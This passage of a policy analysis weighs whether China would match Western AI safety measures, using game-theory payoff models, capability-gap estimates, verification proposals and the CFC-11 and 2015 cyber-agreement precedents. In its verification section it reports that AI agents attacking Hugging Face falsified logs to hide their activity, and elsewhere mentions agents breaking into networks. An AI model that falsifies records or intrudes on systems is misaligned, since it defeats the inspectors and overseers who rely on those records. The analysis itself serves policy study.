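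China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the new rules. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two countries could not settle the matter. Beijing has strong leverage because industry needs its gallium, germanium and antimony, and its suspension of a ban on selling these minerals to the United States was due to expire later that month.

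The chip rules burden Chinese developers, but that burden doesn't count as spending on safety. Developers who cannot rent enough chips may train more slowly without running any extra safety tests. Washington has also not promised to relax the rules if they become more careful. American officials intend the rules partly to slow Chinese developers down.

### Talking, warning and paying

The steps under discussion differ greatly in what they would cost and who would bear it.

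| Step | Main cost | Who would bear it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI risks | Officials' time | Both governments | First round held in September |
| Warnings about serious incidents | Embarrassment, legal trouble, some loss of secrecy | The developer involved and its government | Channel agreed, triggers undefined |
| Exchange of testing practices | Staff time, and perhaps knowledge useful to a rival | Developers and testing bodies | Expected by Bessent, no known exchange |
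| Human approval of major military actions | Slower decisions | Armed forces | Announced only by the American side |
| Shared rules on slowing or halting training | Lost time and lost customers | Developers | Proposed by Liu, adopted by neither government |

Agreeing to talk, like signing a pledge, is weak evidence of good faith because a government gives up almost nothing by doing it. Promising to warn the other side is nearly as easy, and keeping the promise becomes hard only when there is something embarrassing to report. If an agent from a Chinese company broke into an American hospital's network and Beijing told Washington before anyone there had noticed, that would be much better evidence than the September agreement. The same goes for an American agent in a Chinese network.

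In 2026 the United States would have had more known break-ins to report than China, but a private warning would have added little to what American companies had already publicly admitted. Beijing would probably find it harder to give a first warning, because Chinese companies don't have to disclose their incidents publicly.

An agreement to give something up for safety would need more detail than anything the governments have published. It might, for example, bar both countries' developers from releasing the weights of a model above a certain level of hacking ability until 30 days of tests are complete. That would specify who has to wait, for how long and under what conditions. Nothing in the September texts or the published accounts of Shenzhen is that specific.

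Each government can therefore accuse the other of not offering to make sacrifices. Beijing can point out that Trump rejects international rules, that he has said he will not slow down, and that his officials tightened chip controls three days before he came to discuss cooperation. To China, the United States looks like it wants its rival to slow down while it speeds up. Washington can answer that Beijing has rejected a slowdown, prefers a UN process that could take years, and has described human control in terms too general to oblige Alibaba or DeepSeek to do anything.

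Both complaints are accurate about the other government. They are less fair to American developers, some of whom accepted expensive delays in 2026, and to Z.ai, which held back its weights for two weeks. But these companies acted separately, and neither government offered the delays to the other as part of a bargain. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies, where tariffs and the trade truce expiring on 10 January will compete with AI for their attention.

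## Would matching serve Chinese interests?

Matching Western safety measures would probably serve Chinese interests in some cases, such as testing and restricting models that are good at hacking. A mutual slowdown in training is much less attractive to China, because equal delays would leave it in second place. Chinese companies and the Chinese government also have different interests, so one may be willing to match a measure when the other isn't.

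### A worked example

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps clarify the disagreement. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to pay for some safety measure without knowing what the other will choose. The invented numbers below show one side's net benefit.

| | The other side pays | The other side skips |
|---|---|---|
| This side pays | 3 | 0 |
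| This side skips | 2 or 4 | 1 |

Each side gets 3 if both pay and 1 if neither does, and a side that pays alone gets 0. The only uncertain payoff is that of a side that doesn't pay when the other does.

Let *p* be the chance that the other side pays. Paying then brings 3*p* on average. If skipping brings 2 when the other side pays, it brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, on average. Paying is better when 3*p* is more than 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above one half. Each side would want to pay if it were fairly confident that the other would. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a type of coordination game.

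If skipping while the other side pays brings 4, skipping is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. That is always 1 more than paying, so both sides skip and get 1 each, when each would have got 3 if both had paid. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because even a side that is certain the other will pay does better by skipping.

Both sides can have reason to keep paying if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each side pays until the other skips, then never pays again. Let each round count *d* times as much as the one before, where *d* is between 0 and 1. Paying every time is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Skipping brings 4 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Paying is at least as good when *d* is one third or more, so the sides need only moderate concern for the future, provided each quickly notices when the other skips.

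The rounds must also have no known end. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American research institute RAND, explains that if both sides know which round is the last, they will skip in that round, and therefore in the one before, and so on back to the first. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could end the game, because the first country to build it might no longer need the other's cooperation.

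### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Published models of AI races disagree mainly about whether skipping brings the 2 or the 4. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the first country to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either rushes, both suffer a shared cost *c*, such as the expected harm from a runaway system. A careful country racing against a hasty one comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma exactly when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*.

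For example, suppose first place is worth 10 and second place 2, and a careful country still wins a quarter of the time against one that rushes. Rushing then gains 0.25 × 8, or 2. Both countries rush if the shared loss is below 2. If it is above 2, both would prefer to be careful together, but each will still rush if it expects the other to.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a weighted share of its rival's, so pausing alone always makes a country less secure. This conclusion follows almost directly from the formula, which has no term for accidents. The paper justifies the formula on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat, while harm from misaligned AI lies in the future.

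A 2026 forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, does include accidents and finds that the answer depends on how likely people think a catastrophe is. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a probability of catastrophe above 10 per cent turns the race into a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to cooperate if the other does. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar result in *The Manhattan Trap*, starting from the assumptions that lead people to favour racing. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race towards it also raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology.

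*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also finds that the incentives favour cooperation, if the leading nations come to understand the risks of a race. That is a lot to assume, because Graylin heard in Shanghai that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese developers' priorities. A developer that believes the shared harm is close to zero is in a prisoner's dilemma, however great the real danger is.

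Whether matching would serve China's interests also depends on who an accident would harm. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that careful developers spend more and move more slowly, and that only careless developers bear the risk. That fits a company that leaks its own customers' data. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, the harm is closer to the shared harm in the RAND study, so each country has a reason to care what the other's developers do.

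Most of these papers are about a single enormous prize. Safety measures in 2026 usually had less at stake, since a company that skips two weeks of testing gains only two weeks. The realistic number is therefore probably nearer 2 for tests and restricted releases, though it could well be 4 for a long halt in training. Many Chinese developers also aren't competing for that prize. In the filings Qian analysed, most frontier developers were building products for particular commercial uses, and only a minority, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, focused on large general-purpose text models.

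### Why Chinese developers might not pay

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists five things that make cooperation more likely: confidence that others will cooperate, a large benefit if everyone does, a small loss from cooperating when others don't, a small gain from not cooperating when others do, and a bad result if nobody cooperates. Chinese developers have several reasons to expect a large loss if they spend on safety and others don't.

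The first is a shortage of computing power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Reuters reported that Z.ai had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips after Washington tightened its rules on renting them in Asian data centres. A developer short of chips has to run its safety tests on chips it would otherwise use for training or for serving paying customers.

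Competition inside China is also intense. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three frontier champions with a "rotating cast of dozens" in China. Bloomberg Intelligence counts more than 1,100 Chinese language models, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, and its analyst Robert Lea thinks a price war could keep the industry unprofitable until 2030. If Moonshot delays a model by a month, it loses ground to Alibaba and DeepSeek even if every American company does the same.

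Open-weight releases bring Chinese developers users and attention. Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a leading coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Businesses like such models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the American coding company Cursor built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one. The Chinese government gains influence abroad when foreign companies depend on Chinese technology.

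This incentive may be weakening. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers have begun to keep some models closed to make money. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai don't sell chips or any other product that sells better when models are free, so they eventually have to charge for the models themselves. A company that already sells access to a closed model gives up less when it restricts who may use it.

### What China could gain

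The Communist Party wants to control powerful technology for its own reasons. ChinaTalk reports that in June 2026 Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at China's economic planning agency, said China would "manage and control risks, strengthen prevention efforts" and explore cooperation on regulating AI. Irene Zhang, a ChinaTalk writer, takes this to mean that Beijing expects regulators to act before a danger spreads. The Party's desire for control makes Chinese safety spending more likely, but it doesn't make that spending depend on American spending, because Beijing can impose controls at home whatever the Americans do.

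Cyberattacks give Beijing a stronger reason to want restraint from both Chinese and American developers. China's state-owned companies have notoriously poor cybersecurity, according to another ChinaTalk writer, Aqib, who thinks they might be the first victims of a powerful hacking model released without limits. Such a model could come from Moonshot as easily as from OpenAI, and criminals could use either to attack a Chinese power company. If American developers restrict their hacking models but Chinese developers publish theirs, China remains exposed, so Beijing gains little by leaving this kind of safety work to the Americans.

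There is little sign so far that foreign customers reward safer models, though they could. The buyers in these reports care about price, performance and the freedom to adapt a model. One reason, according to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, is that most customers can't judge how safe a complex AI system is and so can't pay more for a safer one. They are more likely to notice when an attacker hijacks the agent running their own software. In the American government's tests, GLM-5.2 did fairly well against hijacking and poorly on withholding sensitive biology, as one would expect if Z.ai mainly put its effort where customers would notice. A single model is weak evidence for that. European law may do more than customers to raise standards.

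A follower can also spend less on some safety measures by copying them. Anthropic has published its capability thresholds and OpenAI has described its monitoring system in detail, so a Chinese developer could adapt both without repeating the research. Abraham and colleagues note that their model leaves out this kind of second-mover advantage. But copying saves only on design. A company that copies OpenAI's monitoring still needs the computing power to run it, and would still face delays if safety work held up a launch.

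### Reactions in China to Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the model whose hacking ability alarmed Washington, gave Chinese companies a target to match and worried Chinese officials. In June 2026 Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie told Elon Musk on X that China would have an equally capable model before the end of the year. According to ChinaTalk, Reuters reported on 7 July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Some future models might be available only inside China or not released publicly.

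Chinese developers would lose foreign users if they limited overseas access, so the limit would count as a sacrifice for safety if that were its purpose. But it could have another purpose. Jordan, a ChinaTalk writer, doubts that Xi would give the world a hacking tool that China could keep for itself. Limiting access would keep the model away from criminals, which helps everyone, but Chinese intelligence agencies would still have it. American officials would probably see this as China keeping an advantage for itself and be reluctant to reward it.

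In July 2026 ChinaTalk asked what would happen when a Chinese developer built a model as capable as Mythos. Three of its writers thought a staged release, starting with ministries and trusted companies, was the most likely outcome or tied for most likely. They gave it a 45 to 65 per cent chance, and an ordinary open release 20 to 45 per cent. Zhang thought the most likely outcome, at 45 per cent, was that the government and the developer would keep the model to themselves.

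The first real case, Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3's weights in August, fell between a staged and an open release. Aqib had become more confident of an open release after Kimi K3 came out "without any fuss" in July. By October, Chinese companies and officials had both become more careful, though still less careful than Anthropic had been with Mythos. Moonshot had removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Beijing had proposed export controls. This record would not include a model that the government had decided to keep secret.

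### The follower's position

China's place behind the United States changes its incentives. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions), and safety slows the team down by the same amount. When the teams know each other's abilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the teams' enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, where a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety falls from 0.3 to 0.1 if the follower narrows the gap from 0.3 to 0.1.

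*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. In one possible outcome, called "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, and the follower keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

Under their formulas, a leader has much more reason than a follower to pause when its rival does. Suppose that the winner takes everything, that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that the leader would win 80 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. At the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they illustrate, a leader whose rival has paused should pause too if catastrophe is at least about 0.04 times as bad as winning is good. For the follower, the threshold is about 3.1 times. The leader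 gains little from racing because it is likely to win anyway, whereas the follower has its best chance of winning when the leader pauses.

A Chinese official might therefore see mutual delay as a bad bargain. If both countries lose six months, the American lead stays the same size. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei's essay on pacing AI development, in which he calls keeping the democracies' lead "as large as possible" a key part of the plan. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is large enough, Beijing has little reason to put the chance of lasting American restraint above one half, so skipping would be the right choice in the stag hunt.

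Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, offer a more hopeful account of a follower that keeps racing. They model two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The danger depends on how far the more advanced company is ahead of that research. When the danger is low, the companies only race. When it is high, restraint is stable and racing by both no longer is. At levels in between, the companies may race or show restraint.

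Fudenberg and Koh wrote mainly about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their restrained outcome, the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, and the follower keeps racing until it catches up. From then on, both pause or slow down together when necessary. A follower that keeps racing while the leader waits is therefore keeping to the arrangement, which is tested only once the follower has caught up.

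Their model assumes that a follower adds no risk while it remains behind. But a Chinese developer that publishes its weights can give criminals abilities that the American leader has restricted, and this danger matters a great deal for China. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress, since a company that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous, but in their model the teams choose once and cannot respond to each other later.

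### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models between three and nine months behind the best American ones.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, via The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models in five fields | About 8 months |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
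| Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models and the frontier, September 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, via Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese models after tighter controls on chips and distillation | Up to 9 months |

The sources also disagree about the trend. According to The Decoder, CAISI says the gap is widening, but the research company Artificial Analysis found it fairly steady. Bloomberg Intelligence found that it shrank from 15 per cent early in 2026 to 3 per cent in October, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. Gaps in scores are hard to convert into months because models' scores bunch together as a test becomes easy. On Artificial Analysis's index, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65 points to 47.

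These estimates also cover only models that outsiders can use. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers might well have much better models in private. American developers might too, so it is unclear whether counting private models would widen or narrow the gap.

### Timing or unwillingness?

American developers took many of their most expensive safety measures after their models became dangerous enough to need them. OpenAI reached that point in July and August 2026, with the Hugging Face break-in and the warning about Astra. If Chinese developers are three to nine months behind, they would reach it between October 2026 and May 2027. A Chinese developer that had not stopped a training run or locked away a model by autumn 2026 might not have had a model dangerous enough to need either step.

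This explanation works for pauses and the strictest limits on access, but not for the missing safety documents. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, when their models were far weaker than the ones Z.ai and DeepSeek offer today. CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro is about as capable as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. OpenAI was already publishing safety results with its major models by then, but DeepSeek has released nothing comparable for V4.

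The evidence on hacking is less clear. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Mythos 5 on one test of finding software flaws. If the two models are equally capable, Z.ai sacrificed much less than Anthropic did at the same level, since it published the weights after two weeks. But Tom's Hardware finds recent Chinese models disappointing, particularly in cybersecurity. If GLM-5.3 is weaker than its score suggests, timing may still explain part of the difference. Either way, Z.ai and Moonshot began to make sacrifices as their models approached the American ones, as the timing explanation predicts.

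The best way to tell whether timing or unwillingness explains the gap is to compare developers when their models reach the same capability, instead of on the same date. The most useful case will be the first Chinese model that independent testers judge to be as good at hacking as Astra. If its developer holds the finished model back for testing and restricts who can use it, timing explains much of the earlier gap. If the developer publishes the weights within days, as Chinese companies usually did before August 2026, that will be strong evidence of unwillingness.

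Two things could confuse the result. A chip shortage can delay a model for months without any extra testing, so the delay should count only if the model was otherwise ready. The same ability may also be less dangerous six months later, if defenders have used American models to fix many of the flaws it can find. In that case, a Chinese developer could reasonably give up less than OpenAI did, but it could hardly justify giving up nothing.

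### Companies and the state

In most race models, each country is a single player. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set priorities and companies follow them, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the many smaller contests within each country could change the result. Those contests matter a great deal in China, where Qian found that private companies have led the development of registered models since 2023. State-owned companies and public laboratories have played a secondary role. China Telecom, for example, had filed five models and China Mobile three.

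A private developer weighs safety against sales, investors and the goodwill of regulators. It would not pay for most of the damage if a criminal used its model to shut down a hospital. The government would have to deal with that damage, so it has more reason than Z.ai or Moonshot to want tests and restricted access. It also wants growth and influence abroad, and officials who care most about those may side with the developers. They may hear few other views, since the people with enough technical knowledge to brief the government on frontier AI usually have a stake in the race, as Lily, another ChinaTalk writer, points out.

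Beijing can change the payoffs for Chinese developers. If two of them face the harder version of the example, in which skipping brings 4 if the other side pays, skipping is worth exactly 1 more than paying. If a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that skips, paying becomes better by 1 whatever its rival does. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* suggests that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety for much the same reason, because regulation, liability and customers make carelessness expensive.

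A penalty also protects developers from one another. Moonshot could spend a month on tests without falling behind Alibaba and DeepSeek if they had to run them too. ChinaTalk's Aqib thinks Chinese developers already talk informally with regulators and would probably seek their approval before releasing an exceptionally capable model. Beijing might therefore not need a new law. It has much less power over its competition with Washington, because neither government can fine the other for skipping tests.

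## Could matching be checked, and what do earlier agreements suggest?

Washington and Beijing can each check some of what the other's developers do for safety, but most of the expensive parts are still hidden. Anyone can test a released model or see when it came out. Outsiders mostly can't see whether a company halted a training run or tested a model before using it internally. Outsiders have caught violations in China of earlier agreements on a banned refrigerant and on commercial hacking, but it took them years.

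### Why the speed of detection matters

Matching is conditional, so each side needs to know whether the other is still paying. In the harder version of the earlier payoff example, where skipping while the other side pays brings 4 instead of 3, cooperation could last if *d*, the weight on each future round, was at least one third. That threshold was calculated on the assumption that each side noticed skipping after one round.

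Suppose skipping goes unnoticed for *k* rounds. A side that skips gets 4 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round afterwards, which is worth (4(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*). Paying every time is worth 3/(1 − *d*), as before, so it is at least as good when *d*ᵏ is one third or more. This requires *d* to be at least 0.76 if skipping goes unnoticed for four rounds, and at least 0.91 for 12 rounds. Governments that expect AI to change the balance of power within a few years may not care much about later rounds.

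Monitoring doesn't have to catch everything. If the other side has a one in four chance each round of noticing that someone has skipped, *d* must be at least 0.67. Detection still takes four rounds on average, but someone tempted to skip can't count on going unnoticed for that long.

In the example, each side permanently stops paying once it believes the other has skipped a payment, so a false alarm would also end the arrangement. Real governments would need some way to ask about suspicious activity before they retaliate.

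Detection also can't help much if a country openly leaves an agreement. The others know at once, but they may already have fallen behind by keeping to the limits. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which argues against signing an AI agreement, distinguishes open withdrawal from secret cheating. Its example of withdrawal is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleship construction.

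### What outsiders can see now

Published test results are the easiest evidence to get, but the developer chooses which results to publish. A company could run ten tests and publish the best three. Outsiders can repeat some tests on the released model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and compare the results.

A model's behaviour is harder to fake, especially if testers can download the weights and try to train away its refusals. Those tests can show how well the safeguards work, but not how much the developer spent on them.

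Large training runs are partly visible because they need big data centres with a lot of electricity. Satellite images can show the buildings, but not which model the chips are training. Even a pause in training might not reduce electricity use, because the developer could use the chips for other work. OpenAI, for example, could have done this when it paused reinforcement learning on some models in August.

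Internal tests and monitoring leave almost no public trace, because they need far fewer chips than training does and the people who know about them work for the developer. The number of safety staff is only slightly better evidence, since a company can call almost any engineer a safety engineer.

When a developer delays a release for safety, outsiders can see when the model comes out but not when it was ready. An open-weight developer could help by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished weights, a short code that anyone can later compare with the released file. A match would show that the weights existed when the developer published the code, so the delay after that date wasn't used for extra training. It wouldn't rule out that the company was waiting for a better launch date.

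### The view from Beijing

Chinese officials have the same problem with American developers, and it is worse in one respect because Chinese testers can't download Claude or GPT-6 Astra as CAISI did GLM-5.2. If they get access to the public service, they can test the model only with its filters, so they can't tell how dangerous it would be without them. They also can't watch internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

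Beijing would also have to take on trust most of what American companies publish about their pauses and accidents. Even METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that examined OpenAI's systems, are American and did so with OpenAI's permission.

More outside checks are due soon. On 3 December 2026 officials met Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia, which had signed the White House accord in September. The companies promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported a White House statement. Even if the audits are thorough, Chinese officials may not believe an auditor hired by an American company under an agreement with the American government, and Washington would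 be just as doubtful about one Alibaba hired under an agreement with Beijing.

### Proposals for verification

The most detailed plan comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed. The plan covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. An inspector would first check that a developer has truthfully declared what its chips did, including any tests on the resulting model, and then check that it isn't using undeclared chips.

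The first check relies on accounting for computing power. For example, a hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips has 900,000 chip-days available over 90 days. If its owner declares 700,000 chip-days of work but power meters suggest every chip was busy throughout, 200,000 chip-days are unaccounted for. An inspector could also rerun small parts of the declared work to see whether they produce the declared results.

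This method suits a limit on the size of training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses such a limit as a stand-in for safety, because the science isn't good enough to check directly whether a model is safe. The method is less useful for checking safety spending. A developer could declare 50,000 chip-days of "safety testing" that mostly made its model better at hacking, and its declared chip-days would still add up to the right total.

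The table adds resident evaluators and incident reports to Baker and colleagues' six methods.

| Method | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip computed | Some exist, but not secure enough against a determined state |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Whether a data centre ran only the declared work | Needs development |
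| Power meters and other sensors | Undeclared work on known chips | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden projects, skipped tests, false reports | Could start with little preparation |
| Staff interviews | The same, if people tell the truth | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centres and private plans | In use, but hard for others to check |
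| Resident outside evaluators | Internal tests, monitoring and reasons for a delay | Outsiders have had some access at OpenAI, with no known US-China arrangement |
| Incident reports | Accidents that a developer notices and admits | Required in China and some American states |

Resident evaluators would reveal the most about the sacrifices a developer makes for safety, because someone working inside Moonshot or Anthropic could see whether a finished model was being held back for tests and whether managers ignored the results. They could also learn valuable trade secrets, so neither government is likely to welcome evaluators sent by the other. Each government might accept evaluators from its own country and exchange a short list of findings, but each would then have to trust the other's evaluators.

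Technical methods are designed to avoid this problem by keeping models and data confidential. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, proposes special hardware in each country's data centres and a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, that could check sensitive records without showing them to either government. According to the report, countries could verify rules on data centres this way within a few years if they made a serious effort, and could verify some simpler agreements with existing hardware.

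AI systems may also make records less reliable. VOA reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. An inspector who relied on logs that an agent could edit might be misled even if the developer was honest.

Interest in verification is growing in both the US and China. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that in July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, argued that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks.

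Neither the Chinese nor the American government has an institution ready to do the checking. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says Beijing lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. It describes the American evaluation process, begun by a June 2026 executive order, as voluntary, contested and incomplete. The main American testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's institute, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*.

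Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovene version of Lee and Hedlin's article, adds that Beijing has sent officials from the internet regulator and the economic planning agency to talk to developers about limiting releases. Those officials could presumably get answers that China's research institutes couldn't, but it is unclear whether they would share them with Washington.

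### The banned refrigerant

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, banned production of CFC-11 worldwide from 2010. Old refrigerators and insulating foam still leak the gas, so scientists expected some emissions to continue. They also expected the amount in the atmosphere to fall faster and faster, but the decline slowed from 2013.

Two networks measured the gas at 13 remote sites around the world, which gave scientists a global total. To locate the source, they took measurements at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and used wind data to work out where the polluted air reaching those stations had come from. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, by scientists involved in the work, says the results "strongly suggest a violation".

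NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency, gives these estimates in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 or 2014–2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China's CFC-11 emissions roughly doubled and then fell below their earlier level. The fall was mainly in Shandong and Hebei, the provinces where scientists had detected the increase. Emissions of two related chemicals, one used to make CFC-11 and the other usually produced alongside it, rose and fell in a similar way. This suggests that someone was producing new CFC-11 and that the emissions weren't just leaks from old foam.

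After scientists announced the problem in 2018 and 2019, the treaty's members and individual countries stepped up their efforts to stop production. Empa's *International team to tackle atmospheric pollution* notes that emissions were falling again less than two years after the suspected production became widely known. According to the University of Bristol, treaty members also began extending atmospheric monitoring to more regions. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* describes measurements of one of the related chemicals from two sites inside China, which were more sensitive to emissions from eastern China than Gosan was.

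Exposure probably helped, but it may not explain the whole fall in emissions. Production in eastern China seems to have begun falling during 2017 and 2018, perhaps before the first announcement. The region's emissions were already lower in 2018 than in the previous years, but scientists didn't publicly trace them there until 2019. NOAA doesn't separate the effect of Chinese enforcement from other causes.

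The fall in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China accounts for about 60 per cent of the global fall, give or take 30 percentage points. NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)*, by a co-author of the global study, suggests that the rest probably came from places without monitoring stations. It would therefore be wrong to blame all the extra emissions on China just because scientists were monitoring emissions there.

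Detection was also slow, since emissions began rising in 2013 and the rise was first announced in 2018. If each round of the payoff example lasted a year, a five-year delay would require *d* to be at least 0.80. By 2019, foam and other products in eastern China held about 75,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, much of which will leak out in later years. An AI developer that publishes dangerous model weights creates a similar problem, because catching the developer doesn't remove the copies other people have downloaded.

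Still, this case is encouraging for people who think China can respond when outsiders expose a violation. Foreign scientists needed no permission to measure air that had left China, and two independent networks found the same decline. In AI, outsiders can make similar independent checks only on released models, and they couldn't detect from abroad that a developer had skipped a biology test.

Beijing's incentives were also different. CFC-11 was an old chemical under a worldwide ban, so Beijing gave up little of strategic value by stopping illegal producers, compared with what it would give up by slowing DeepSeek.

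### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The agreement still allowed spying for national security. Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015) note in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a briefing for the American Congress, that Xi had already made the promise in his own name in a speech in Seattle. They also report doubts about whether China's armed forces shared his intentions.

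The agreement created a dialogue, planned for twice a year, to review how well each country answered requests for help with malicious hacking. The agreement had no enforcement mechanism, as Conventus Law (2015) pointed out. The September 2026 arrangements for AI incidents have neither enforcement nor verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), which compares them to Cold War measures for building confidence between rivals.

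Early figures suggested that Chinese economic cyber-espionage in the US had fallen sharply. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported a 90 per cent fall in breaches over two years, based on data from the US security company FireEye. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives a peak of more than 70 intrusions in April 2014, and The Christian Science Monitor reported only a handful by June 2016.

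The timing weakens the case that the agreement caused the decline in intrusions. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Intrusions dropped again just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged this to avoid embarrassment.

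FireEye thought several causes had worked together. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and stopping officials from using state resources for private hacking. Security companies had exposed Chinese operations. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014 and threatened sanctions in 2015. The agreement may have resulted partly from that pressure.

Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, adds less reassuring explanations for the fall. The hackers might have become better at hiding or more selective about their targets, or the targets might have improved their defences. He also points out that a count of intrusions can't show compliance with this particular promise, which depends on whether hackers passed stolen secrets to Chinese companies to give them a commercial advantage.

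The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at America's National Security Agency, said the Chinese were "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and their behaviour had worsened over the past year. The following month, Geller reported in Politico that the hacking had returned to its previous pace as trade tensions grew.

In December the United States charged two men with hacking for a group called APT10. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the men worked with a branch of China's Ministry of State Security, and the group was active from about 2006 to 2018. One of its campaigns, against companies that manage other companies' computer systems, began in 2014 and continued after Xi's promise. SecurityWeek reports that Britain also accused China of breaking a similar commitment. Both are government accusations, and the U.S. indictment does not establish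 guilt.

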